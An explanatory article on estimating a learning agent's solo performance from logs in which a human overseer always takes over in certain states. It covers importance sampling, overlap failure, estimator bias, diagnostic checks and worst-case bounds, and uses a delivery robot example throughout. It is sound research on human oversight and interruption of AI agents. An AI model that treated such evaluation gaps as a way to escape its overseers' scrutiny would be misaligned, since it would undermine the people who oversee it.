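# Deterministic human takeovers and the overlap problem in evaluating a learning agent

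## Takeovers, control logs and importance sampling

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. While the agent is learning, and often afterwards, a human overseer, such as a safety driver in a car or a remote pilot on the ground, stands ready to take control. The log of a supervised run therefore mixes the agent's decisions with the overseer's, and anyone who wants to know how the agent would perform alone has to correct for this. The standard correction is importance sampling, which counts some logged decisions more heavily and others less so that, on average, the log resembles one the agent would have produced by itself. The method requires at least some examples of everything the agent might do, but an overseer who always takes over in a certain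 situation may leave no examples of what the agent would have done there.

### The agent, the overseer and the log

A state s describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to fix the odds of what happens next, given the action. An action a is what the agent, or whoever has control, does in that state. A reward is a number that follows the action, and an episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a single delivery. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent, when in control, takes action a in state s. The agent's value is the average total reward it would collect per episode if it kept control throughout. Because a learning agent changes, π here means one frozen version of it, the version we want to evaluate.

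If an agent has a memory, the state must include it. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that steer with a recurrent network, which keeps an internal summary of past observations. Temporary overrides degraded that summary, and the risk of collision rose after the agent regained control. Two drones at the same position with different memories may steer differently, so a log of positions alone would not determine π(a|s).

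The overseer adds two more quantities. The takeover rule g(s) is the probability that the overseer takes control in state s, and the human policy h(a|s) is the probability that the overseer, once in control, takes action a. Together with π they make up the behaviour policy b, the policy that actually produced the log:

b(a|s) = g(s)h(a|s) + (1 − g(s))π(a|s)

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, use a mixture of this form to study how an agent can learn under interruptions without coming to avoid or seek them. They write g(s) as the product of an initiation function, which indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and a number θ, which caps the probability that the interruption happens. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the initiation function is 1 when someone has pushed a button and 0 otherwise.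 Conrad and colleagues fix θ at 1 because they assume that an override in deployment always takes effect. With both choices, g(s) can only be 0 or 1, so the takeover rule is deterministic. The states where g(s) = 1 form the takeover region, where the agent never acts and b equals h.

Such rules can arise in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises those who deploy AI agents to determine thresholds for intervention, and a threshold that operators apply without exception is a deterministic takeover rule. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a study of self-driving cars, uses the same mixture, with a switch that is 1 when the human drives and 0 when the car does. In that study, however, the human takes over when the car's action differs from the human's own, so the takeover depends on the agent's intended action as well as the state.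 The simpler g(s) depends only on the state, so it cannot represent such vetoes.

### A robot at a blind corner

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for a safe, punctual delivery and 0 otherwise. In 80% of episodes the way is clear, the agent keeps control, and 90% of deliveries succeed. In the other 20% the robot comes to a blind corner, where the overseer always takes over and brakes, and half of the deliveries succeed. Without a takeover, the agent would proceed at the corner with probability 0.7 and brake with probability 0.3. Proceeding would succeed only 10% of the time, but the analyst studying the log does not know this.

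| Situation | Action | Agent alone, π | In the log, b | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear way (80% of episodes) | normal driving | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Blind corner (20%) | proceed | 0.7 | 0 | 10%, unknown to the analyst |
| Blind corner (20%) | brake | 0.3 | 1 | 50% |

At the corner, the agent alone would succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. Its true value is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.764. The agent and the overseer together have a value of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and a plain average of the logged rewards converges to this higher value.

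The number to plan with is 0.82 as long as the overseer stays and behaves as before. But the overseer may later be absent or slow, or the operator may remove the overseer because the record looks good. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models an alert human as intervening early when the robot's performance degrades, while a tired or trusting one may leave it in control for longer. The robot's own 22% at the corner matters more when takeovers are less dependable.

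### Reweighting a single decision

Let r(s,a) stand for the average reward after action a in state s. If an episode contains only one decision, the agent's value in state s is a sum over the actions it might take:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a)

The log offers averages under b instead. Multiplying and dividing each term by b(a|s) gives

V(s) = Σₐ b(a|s) × [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × r(s,a)

Logged actions occur with probabilities b(a|s), so the right-hand side is the average, over the log, of the reward times the ratio in brackets, which is called the importance weight. To compute this average, the analyst multiplies the reward at each logged visit to s by the weight of the action taken, then averages the products.

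Suppose a different overseer also took over at every blind corner but tossed a coin to decide whether to proceed or brake. Proceeding then has weight 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and braking has weight 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.4 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.22, which equals the agent's own success rate at the corner, even though the agent never had control there.

The derivation divides by b(a|s), so it can fail when b(a|s) is zero. If the agent would never take the action, this does no harm, because the term is zero in the first sum, and Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, sets the ratio to zero. If the agent might take the action, the first sum contains a term with no counterpart in the log. The derivation therefore requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that every action the agent might take in a state it might reach must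 have positive probability under the behaviour policy. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that most results that recover a policy's value from logs assume some version of this condition. The overseer in the running example always brakes, so b(proceed|corner) = 0 while π(proceed|corner) = 0.7. Overlap fails, and the weighted average is in general biased.

Inside the takeover region, overlap fails only if h leaves out an action that π includes, so certain takeover can occur without missing overlap. Armstrong proves that in finite problems, whenever overlap holds, one can rewrite the behaviour policy as a mixture in which the agent's own policy has a positive share. The coin-tossing overseer, for instance, produces the same frequencies of proceeding and braking as an overseer who leaves the agent in control five times out of seven and brakes the other two.

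Overlap is not sufficient, because the weights correct only how often each action occurs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the other assumptions needed. An action must mean the same thing whoever performs it. If the overseer brakes more smoothly than the robot, the overseer's 50% is a different action from the robot's. The choice of action also must not depend on anything outside the recorded state that affects the outcome. An overseer who proceeds only after hearing no footsteps round the corner will proceed successfully more often than the robot would, and reweighting by recorded states cannot remove the difference.

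### Reweighting a whole episode

Most tasks involve a chain of decisions. If the agent acts alone, the probability of an episode that runs through states s₁ to sₙ with actions a₁ to aₙ is

p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ)

where the p's are the probabilities with which the environment supplies the first state and each later one. Under the behaviour policy the same episode has the same p's, with b in place of π. Divide one expression by the other and the p's cancel, a step that Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, set out line by line. What remains is a product of the one-step weights:

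w = [π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(aₙ|sₙ)/b(aₙ|sₙ)]

The analyst therefore needs no model of the streets or the traffic. If G is the total reward of an episode, the estimate of the agent's value is the average of w × G over the logged episodes. The expected value of this estimate is the sum of b's probability × w × G over all episodes that can occur in the log. Since w converts b's probability into π's, this sum equals the agent's value, provided that every episode the agent could produce can also occur in the log.

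Deterministic takeovers simplify the product. Wherever the agent had control, b equals π and the factor is 1. Only decisions in the takeover region change the weight, each by a factor of π(a|s)/h(a|s), and the analyst must know or estimate both probabilities.

Overlap now has to hold at every step. Liu and Xiong argue by induction. The log and the agent share their starting states. If the log can reach a state, and each action the agent might take there has positive probability in the log, then the log can also reach every state the agent might reach next. The argument fails if even one of these actions is missing, and the log may then lack later states too. On a longer route, for example, a log in which no robot proceeded at the corner may also lack the situations a robot would face after proceeding.

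A long product of ratios causes problems even when overlap holds, so the two issues should be kept separate. Rawat calculates every weight in a small engine-replacement problem. The policy under evaluation keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, while the logged choices come from a fair coin. A logged choice that agrees with the policy has weight 1/0.5 = 2, and one that disagrees has weight 0. Of twelve logged episodes of four steps each, only one agrees with the policy throughout. It has weight 16, and the estimate of 2.97 depends on it alone. The exact value is 2.05. Per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, uses more of the log and gives 1.84. The variance of the product of weights rises from 3 for episodes of two steps to 1,023 for episodes of ten.

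More episodes would shrink these errors, which come from a small sample, but would not fix missing overlap. A quantity is identified if the distribution of the logged data and the stated assumptions together determine it uniquely, so that sampling error is the only obstacle to learning it. Liu and Xiong state that if the evaluated policy might take an action in a reachable state that the logging policy never takes there, no number of logged episodes identifies the reward that follows. A million more deliveries under the always-braking overseer would add about 200,000 visits to the corner, but the robot would not proceed in any of them.

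### What the agent would do, and what would follow

Calculating the agent's value at the corner involves multiplying two kinds of quantity, which require different evidence. The probabilities π(a|s) describe how likely the agent is to take each action in a state. The average rewards r(s,a) describe what would follow from each action, which in a longer task includes the whole course of events after it.

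Evidence of the first kind can be easy to collect, even inside the takeover region. The drones of Conrad and colleagues keep computing a turn command while a supervisor steers, so the software has both the command the agent proposed and the one the aircraft carried out. A recorded proposal is the action the agent would have taken, saved in the log even though the overseer's action was carried out instead. Conrad and colleagues use two terms from Langlois and Everitt for this distinction, "virtual policy" for the source of the proposals and "empirical policy" for what the system executes, written here as π and b. With enough recorded proposals from the blind corner, the analyst would learn that the robot proposes to proceed 70% of the time. Running a copy of the agent on the recorded states would also work, if the states are complete.

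However, an overridden proposal has no observed outcome. When the robot proposes to proceed and the overseer brakes, the delivery that follows, on time or late, results from the braking. Conrad and colleagues had to account for this in training. Their algorithm normally strengthens or weakens an action according to how well things went afterwards. During an override, they set this learning signal to zero for the agent's proposal because the reward came from someone else's action. The part of the system that predicts future reward still learns from what happened.

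Trials on a closed course might also establish that proceeding succeeds 10% of the time without showing how often a new version of the agent would try it. For braking at the corner, recorded proposals give the agent's 0.3 probability of proposing it, and the overseer's own braking gives the 50% success rate, if the robot brakes as the overseer does. For proceeding, the log with recorded proposals gives only the 0.7 probability that the agent proposes it. Direct evidence of the success rate requires someone to proceed at the corner. An overseer who occasionally, at random, left the agent in control would produce such cases, but nine in ten of them would be failed deliveries.

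## How certain takeover breaks the estimate

In the takeover region, where g(s) = 1 and b equals h, every logged action is the human's. The estimate fails if the agent might take an action there that the human never takes. Otherwise it can still work, as it did with the coin-tossing overseer.

### Which actions the log loses

Overlap can hold for one action and fail for another in the same state. At the blind corner, we can use the log to estimate how much braking contributes to the robot's success rate, 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The overseer never proceeds there, so we can't estimate the contribution from proceeding, 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

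If the overseer occasionally did what the robot would do, the data would be usable. Suppose the overseer still took over every time but proceeded in a random 5% of takeovers. Proceeding would have weight 0.7/0.05 = 14 and braking 0.3/0.95 ≈ 0.316, so the weighted average at the corner would be 0.05 × 14 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.22, which is correct. The estimate would be noisy because in 1,000 deliveries the overseer would proceed only about ten times and succeed about once. That one success would add 14/1,000 = 0.014 to the estimate, a contribution that is always missing if the overseer never proceeds.

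At the other extreme, the human might take only actions that the agent never would. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that a log containing only such actions produces an estimate of zero. A robot that always proceeded would get an estimate of zero for the corner, however many deliveries the overseer completed there.

### Several answers from one log

On the clear way the importance weight is 1, and at the corner the weight for braking is 0.3. With unlimited data, ordinary importance sampling converges to

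0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75

The true value is 0.764. The estimate omits the 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 that the robot would have earned by proceeding. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that, in any problem with a single decision, the estimate falls short by the average reward that the evaluated policy would collect from actions the log cannot contain. Ordinary weighting thus scores every missing action as if its reward were 0.

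The weight for proceeding would require a division by zero, but no error message appears because a program calculates weights only for the actions in the log, and each of those had a positive probability. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that always shows users the same one of six possible rankings. A new policy would show that ranking 10% of the time, so the ranking's weight is 0.1. The weights of the other five are undefined, but those rankings never appear in the log.

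The standard error, the usual measure of sampling noise, does not reveal the problem either. For 10,000 deliveries, it is about 0.006 if the overseer proceeds in 5% of takeovers and about 0.03 if the overseer proceeds in 0.1%, because each of those cases has a weight of 700. If the overseer never proceeds, it drops to 0.004. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.742 to 0.758 and excludes the true value. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) reports the same pattern in experiments with data from a video app. Removing more actions from the log increased the bias of the weighted estimate but reduced its variance, so its total error rose only slowly.

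The meaning of a score of 0 also depends on the reward scale. Suppose the operator subtracts 1 from every reward, so a success counts as 0 and a failure as −1. The weighted average becomes 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.11, and adding the 1 back gives 0.89. The missing action still scores 0, but 0 now stands for a successful delivery. With full overlap the weights average 1, so in a large log the subtraction lowers the estimate by 1 and adding 1 back restores it. Here the weights average 0.86, so the subtraction lowers the estimate by only 0.86, and adding 1 back leaves it 0.14 higher than before.

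Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, recommend an estimator without this defect. It divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of episodes, so adding a constant to every reward changes the estimate by exactly that constant. They prove that it converges to the true value if the logging policy gives every action a positive probability. The always-braking overseer violates this condition, and the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.75/0.86 = 0.872. Dividing by 0.86 amounts to assuming that the missing behaviour would succeed at the weighted average rate of all other behaviour.

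An analyst might avoid weights by crediting the agent with the human's results, which gives the plain average of 0.82. Alternatively, the analyst might drop every episode with a takeover, which leaves only the clear way and gives 0.90.

These estimates differ only in how they treat the gap. If braking works equally well for robot and overseer, the robot's value is 0.75, which the log determines, plus 0.14 times the unknown success rate of proceeding. Each estimate therefore corresponds to a particular guess at that rate.

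| Method | Estimate | Implied success rate of proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.764 | 10% |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.75 | 0% |
| Crediting the agent with the human's results | 0.82 | 50% |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.872 | 87% |
| Ordinary importance sampling, rewards lowered by 1 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Dropping episodes with takeovers | 0.90 | 107% |

The last figure is wrong whatever the robot's success rate at getting round the corner, because dropping the takeovers removes the evidence that braking there works only half of the time. Without further assumptions, the true value could lie anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89. Ordinary importance sampling comes closest here only because proceeding is almost as bad as certain failure. If the robot could get round the corner 90% of the time, its true value would be 0.876, but the log would be the same and the estimate would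 still be 0.75.

### The average weight as a diagnostic

The average weight of 0.86 is a useful warning sign because a value below 1 means that the log cannot contain some of the actions the agent would take. In any one state, the average weight is the sum of b(a|s) × π(a|s)/b(a|s) over the actions that can occur in the log. The b's cancel, which leaves the total probability that the agent takes one of those actions. This total is 1 if the log can contain every action the agent might take. It is 1 on the clear way and 0.3 at the corner, so the average over all episodes is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. The missing 0.14 is the probability that the robot, acting alone, would do something in an episode that the log cannot contain. Sachdeva and colleagues call this probability the support divergence and prove that it and the expected average weight always sum to 1.

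The check requires only the agent's probability for each logged action, which the analyst can get by running the frozen agent on the recorded states. The analyst doesn't need to know what would have happened if the agent had proceeded. The check also works with little data. After 100 deliveries, the average weight would be about 0.86 with a standard error of 0.03, well below 1. The self-normalised estimator divides by this same average, so an analyst who sees only the final estimate of 0.872 cannot tell that the average weight was too low.

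London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, built formal tests from the average weight and tried them on synthetic logs of 100,000 records with ten possible actions. They made the rarest action unavailable in a fraction of the records, and the tests hardly ever missed the problem when that fraction was 10% or more. One test uses an imaginary policy that picks all actions equally often, so it reacts to any missing action. Weights based on the agent's own policy react only to missing actions that the agent might take, which are the ones that matter for its value.

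A low average weight reveals a problem, but the average can also be 1 when the recorded probabilities are wrong. Suppose the robot's software stores the agent's own probability for whatever action the robot carries out, even when a human overrides the agent. It would record 0.3 for braking at the corner, and the weight would be 0.3/0.3 = 1. The average weight would then be 1, and the estimate would be 0.82, the plain average again. London and Joachims warn that any component able to filter or override a policy's choices can make the recorded probabilities wrong, and they show that such errors can cancel. With recorded probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and true ones of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, the average weight for a policy that picks all three actions equally often is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1)/3 = 1.

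Their remedy is to test one action at a time, using a policy that always picks it. The average weight at the corner should be 1, but in the faulty robot log it would be 0 for a policy that always proceeds and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for one that always brakes.

If the analyst instead has to estimate the human policy from the log, looking for zeros in the fitted model is a poor test of overlap. Rafieian notes in *A Matrix Completion Solution to the Problem of Ignoring the Ignorability Assumption* that models fitted in the usual way never predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A fitted model might give the overseer a 1% chance of proceeding at the corner, which would make a gap in overlap look like rare behaviour. The average weight would still be about 0.86, because no logged episode would show the overseer proceeding there.

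But checking the average weight does not reveal influences missing from the recorded state. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that if the analyst estimates the probabilities from logged frequencies, the expected average weight is 1 even when something unrecorded affects both the action and the result. Data from the overseer who listens for footsteps before proceeding would therefore pass the check, although the estimate would be too high.

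### Why a reward model does not fill the gap

Another common method, the doubly robust estimator, combines weights with a model that predicts the reward of each action. Let q(s,a) be the prediction. For each logged decision, the estimator computes

Σₐ′ π(a′|s) q(s,a′) + [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] × (r − q(s,a))

where a is the logged action and r the observed reward. The sum is the model's prediction for the agent, and the term after it corrects that prediction with the model's error on the logged action. The average over all logged decisions is the estimate. With full overlap, correct weights make up for a bad model and a correct model makes up for bad weights, hence the name.

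Suppose the model wrongly predicts that braking at the corner succeeds 70% of the time. Braking then contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the prediction, and the correction averages 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.06, which leaves the correct 0.15. Proceeding contributes 0.7 × q(corner, proceed), which is never corrected because the log contains no case of proceeding at the corner. The estimate over all episodes is therefore 0.75 + 0.14 × q(corner, proceed).

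A model that has learned that half of all deliveries through the corner succeed would predict 50% and give an estimate of 0.82. A model that treats proceeding like normal driving on the clear way would predict 90% and give 0.876. Only a model that predicts 10% gives the true value of 0.764, and the log from the corner contains no evidence that favors this prediction. The analyst may have grounds for a better guess, for example if the robot keeps control in similar places nearby, but the guess would rely on an assumption about the corner that the analyst cannot test with the corner's own log.

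A reward model that fits the logged rewards well can therefore still give a biased estimate. *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, which studies actions absent from the log, finds that the bias depends on the reward model's average error on the actions the evaluated policy would take. The robot takes the unlogged action in 70% of its visits to the corner, so this average error can be large even if the model predicts the reward for the overseer's braking perfectly.

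Experiments by Natsubori and colleagues support this. They used viewing records for 1,411 users and 30 videos, in which nearly every user's response to every video was known, so they could calculate the true value of a policy. They then simulated logs in which some users always received the same recommendation. As the share of these users grew to about 70%, the bias of both the ordinary weighted estimate and the doubly robust estimate increased.

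### Deleting the interrupted episodes

Dropping episodes with takeovers can reverse which action looks better, even though the remaining episodes contain only the agent's own actions. In Armstrong's example, an agent chooses between actions a and b in a starting state, and rewards one step later are multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Action b is worth γ/2. Action a leads to a fork where chance decides which way the agent goes. Armstrong's figures fit two equally likely branches, one with a reward of 2/3 and the other with none. Action a is then worth γ × (1/2 × 2/3) = γ/3, so b is better.

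Now suppose the overseer interrupts whenever the agent enters the bad branch, and someone deletes those episodes. In the remaining log, action a always leads to the good branch, so its estimated value rises to 2γ/3. The estimate for b is still γ/2, so a now looks better. An agent that learns from this log will choose a, so it will enter the bad branch and need interrupting more often than before.

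The deletion causes the error because it depends on what happened after the agent acted. It removes the bad results of action a and keeps the good ones. The same error can occur when takeover is not certain. If the overseer interrupts a random 90% of episodes on the bad branch, one bad episode remains for every ten good ones, and the estimate for a is about 0.61γ, still above γ/2. The analyst could correct this by giving each remaining bad episode a weight of 10, but when interruption is certain, there are no bad episodes left to reweight.

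The filtered log can still be used to estimate correctly how well the agent does in situations where the overseer leaves it alone. Rafieian shows this with simulated experiments on the effect of a treatment, such as sending a user a notification. In one simulation with 100,000 observations, a quarter of cases always received the treatment, with an effect of 8, and a quarter never did, with an effect of 1. The rest received it at random, with an effect of 2, so the average effect across all cases was 3.25. A weighted estimator that dropped the cases with certain treatment or certain non-treatment returned 1.99. Double machine learning, which uses flexible models to adjust for differences between cases, returned 2.01. Both had estimated the effect in the randomised half rather than the overall average. In a run with only 1,000 observations, the weighted estimator returned 3.04, which was closer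 to 3.25 by luck.

Rafieian proves that the error can be any size. It is also likely to be large in practice, because algorithms that assign treatments with certainty usually do so where they predict an unusually large or small effect. Overseers similarly take over where they expect the agent to fail, so a log without takeovers will tend to make the agent look better than it is.

### Choosing between versions of an agent

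Developers of a learning agent often have several versions and want to keep the best. An error that was the same for every version would not affect this choice, but the error from missing overlap depends on how often each version takes the unlogged action. For three versions of the delivery robot that differ only at the corner, ordinary importance sampling gives these results:

| Behaviour at the corner | True value | Estimate with rewards 1 and 0 | Estimate with rewards 0 and −1, then raised by 1 |
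|---|---|---|---|
| Always brakes | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Proceeds 70% of the time | 0.764 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Always proceeds | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The ranking is correct with rewards of 1 and 0 but reversed with rewards of 0 and −1, so the version that always takes the untested action comes first. The first scale is safer but not reliable. If proceeding succeeded 90% of the time, the version that always proceeds would be the best of the three, but it would still come last on the first scale.

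Sachdeva and colleagues prove that picking the policy with the highest weighted estimate can lose value even with unlimited data. For any set of candidate policies that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which the loss can be at least the full range of the rewards times the largest support divergence in the set. In their example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1, and a bad policy has a value of −0.7 and takes unlogged actions 60% of the time. If each unlogged action has a reward of −1, those actions account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. The estimate omits that part, so the bad policy scores −0.1 and ties with the good one.

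They also measured the effect in an experiment where an image classifier chose a label for each picture in CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes. The log recorded only whether the chosen label was right. They set every label probability below 0.01 to zero and made the classifier's choices progressively more one-sided, so that more labels disappeared from the log. New classifiers trained on these logs with ordinary importance sampling performed worse as more labels went missing. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 made the results much worse.

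Banning the unlogged actions also performed poorly, probably because the ban excluded some of the best choices. Doubly robust training did well when the reward model was good, but its results declined substantially when the researchers hid some of the input features from that model. They recommended limiting how often a new policy may take unlogged actions, enforced by keeping the policy's average weight close to 1. This limit helps a developer who is free to choose another policy, but it does not help estimate the value of a robot that already proceeds 70% of the time.

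### States beyond the missing action

In longer tasks the gap can spread beyond the takeover region. Suppose the only way into a narrow lane is to proceed at the corner, and the overseer would leave the agent in control in the lane, so g would be 0 there. The log still contains no decisions made in the lane by either the agent or the human.

Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call regions that the evaluated policy visits often but the log covers poorly "audit blind spots". They use a form of importance sampling that avoids long products of weights. It weights each state-action pair by how often the agent would visit it, divided by how often the pair appears in the log. If a pair never appears in the log, the divisor is zero, and, as in Liu and Xiong's result, more runs under the same logging policy do not help.

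A rarely visited state is a much milder problem. Rawat describes a maintenance crew that almost never lets a machine become worn, while the policy under evaluation would spend nearly a third of its time in the worn state, with later periods weighted less. By the same measure, only 4.2% of the log shows a worn machine being replaced, the action for which data is most needed to evaluate that policy. The estimate will be imprecise, but more data will improve it. If the crew replaced every machine before it wore out, the log would contain no replacements of worn machines, and more data would not help.

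Small gaps also add up over an episode. Suppose an agent meets 20 certain takeovers on a route and at each one has a 5% chance of doing something the human never does. Its chance of staying within the log's coverage through all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The average weight of whole episodes would be 0.36, and 64% of the agent's episodes would have no counterpart in the log. Per-decision importance sampling still counts the rewards before the first missing action correctly, but it counts all later rewards as 0. If the rewards are penalties, such as −1 for every minute of delay, an agent that leaves the log's coverage appears to receive no further penalties.

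A simulator built from the log would have to assume where proceeding leads. The algorithm of Li and colleagues, which selects new test runs to cover blind spots, initially assumes that an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state. Test runs that try the action then replace this default with real observations. A simulator built only from the takeover log would keep the default, and its estimate for the lane would depend on that assumption.

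## What the logs do and do not determine about the agent

Every estimate of the robot's value in the previous section depended on a guess about what happens when the robot proceeds at the corner. No estimator that uses only the same log can avoid this guess. To prove this, we only need to describe two worlds where the robot's value differs but the log is the same.

### Two worlds and two agents

Proceeding at the blind corner succeeds 10% of the time in world A, as in the running example, and 90% of the time in world B, perhaps because the street beyond the corner is nearly always empty there. The worlds are otherwise alike. The robot's value is 0.764 in world A and 0.72 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.876 in world B.

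The probability of a logged delivery is the probability of the situation, times the probability of the action under the behaviour policy b, times the probability of the reward given both. Worlds A and B differ only in the probability of the reward when someone proceeds at the corner. Because the overseer always brakes there, b(proceed|corner) is zero, so a delivery in which someone proceeds at the corner has probability zero in both worlds. Every other delivery is equally probable in A and B. The logs therefore follow the same distribution in both worlds, however many deliveries they contain.

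An estimate is calculated from the log, so it cannot depend on which world produced the log. The true values in the two worlds differ by 0.112, so whatever number a method converges to is off by at least 0.056 in one of them. If proceeding never succeeded in one world and always succeeded in the other, the values would differ by 0.14, and the error would be at least 0.07 in one of them.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits this way of reasoning to the economist Tjalling Koopmans. In 1949 Koopmans suggested imagining that the analyst knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, then asking what remains unknown. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, call this remainder irreducible uncertainty.

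The construction works whenever the agent might reach a state and take an action there that the log cannot contain. Changing only the reward after that action gives a second world with the same log. The proof fails only if the analyst's assumptions exclude one of the worlds, for example by limiting how much success rates can differ between the corner and nearby places.

The logs also do not determine what the agent itself would do where the overseer always takes over. Suppose two robots drive identically except at the corner, where one would always brake and the other would always proceed. The overseer takes over before either can act, so their logs have the same distribution. In world A their values are 0.82 and 0.74 respectively. Even an analyst who had learned from trials on a closed course that proceeding succeeds 10% of the time could say only that the robot's value is between 0.74 and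 0.82. This second gap affects people who have the log but not the agent, such as an outside investigator, or a developer whose training run has overwritten that version. Anyone who still has the frozen agent can run it on the recorded states to see what it would do.

### What the log still determines

If the analyst cuts off every logged episode when the agent first enters the takeover region, the agent made all the decisions in what remains. The shortened episodes have exactly the same distribution as if the agent had run alone and its episodes had been cut off at the same boundary. The analyst can therefore estimate anything about the agent's behavior before its first takeover with a plain average over the shortened log, without reweighting. This includes the average reward collected up to that point, the share of episodes that reach the takeover region, how long the agent takes to get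 there and the states in which it arrives.

This requires the takeover rule to be deterministic and to depend only on the state. If the overseer took over in some states with probability 0.3, the takeovers would cut short some logged episodes that the agent alone would have continued, and the analyst would have to give more weight to the episodes that were not cut short.

The log shows how often the robot would reach a first takeover state without the overseer, but not how often it would reach later ones. If trips on a longer route average three takeovers, that average depends on both the robot and the overseer. Without the overseer, the robot's own actions in the first takeover state would affect whether it ever reached another. The log also identifies π(a|s) in the states that follow the overseer's return of control, but the robot might never have reached some of those states by itself.

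In an example from *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a gripper misses a mug, an operator takes over and corrects the motion, and the robot then finishes the task. The survey still classifies this as an assisted episode, even though the robot was in control when it succeeded.

An analyst can also identify the value of the agent and overseer together, because the log records their joint work. The table below shows what the analyst can and cannot determine from the delivery robot's log and the assumption that braking works equally well for robot and human.

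| Quantity | What the log determines |
|---|---|
| Share of deliveries that reach the corner | 20% |
| Average reward from deliveries without a takeover, per delivery overall | 0.72 |
| Success rate of braking at the corner | 50% |
| Value of robot and overseer together | 0.82 |
| Robot's probability of proceeding at the corner | anything from 0 to 100% |
| Success rate of proceeding at the corner | anything from 0 to 100% |
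| Robot's value alone | anything from 0.72 to 0.92 |

### Worst-case bounds

The last row of the table is an example of partial identification, in which the data and assumptions confine a quantity to a range without fixing it. Manski developed the method in 1989 for surveys in which some people do not answer. The average outcome in the whole population is

P(observed) × average among the observed + P(missing) × average among the missing

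We can estimate everything needed to calculate the population average from a large sample, except the average of the missing outcomes. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so does that average. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lowest and highest possible values of the population average, which differ by P(missing).

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply the same idea to policies. They split a policy's value into a part from actions the log can contain and a part from actions it cannot. They estimate the first part by importance sampling and bound the second. If the analyst knows that the delivery robot proceeds 70% of the time, the first part is 0.75 and the second lies between 0 and 0.14, so the policy's value again lies between 0.75 and 0.89.

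No method can narrow this interval using only the log and the range of the rewards, because every value inside it is the true value in some world that would have produced the same log. For instance, the true value is 0.80 in a world where proceeding succeeds about 36% of the time.

The interval's width of 0.14 is smaller than the 20% share of deliveries with a takeover because the robot would have braked anyway in some of those deliveries. The width equals 1 minus the average importance weight of 0.86, so the average weight also indicates how much the log leaves undetermined when rewards run from 0 to 1. The bounds do not depend on the reward scale, but the ordinary importance sampling estimate does. It is 0.75 on one scale and 0.89 on the other, and these are the two ends of the interval.

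If the analyst doesn't know what the robot would do at the corner, the robot's lowest and highest possible values both occur when it always proceeds there. Its value is 0.72 if proceeding always fails and 0.92 if proceeding always succeeds.

| What the analyst knows about the corner, besides the log | Possible values of the robot alone |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| That proceeding succeeds 10% of the time | 0.74 to 0.82 |
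| That the robot proceeds 70% of the time | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| Both | 0.764 |

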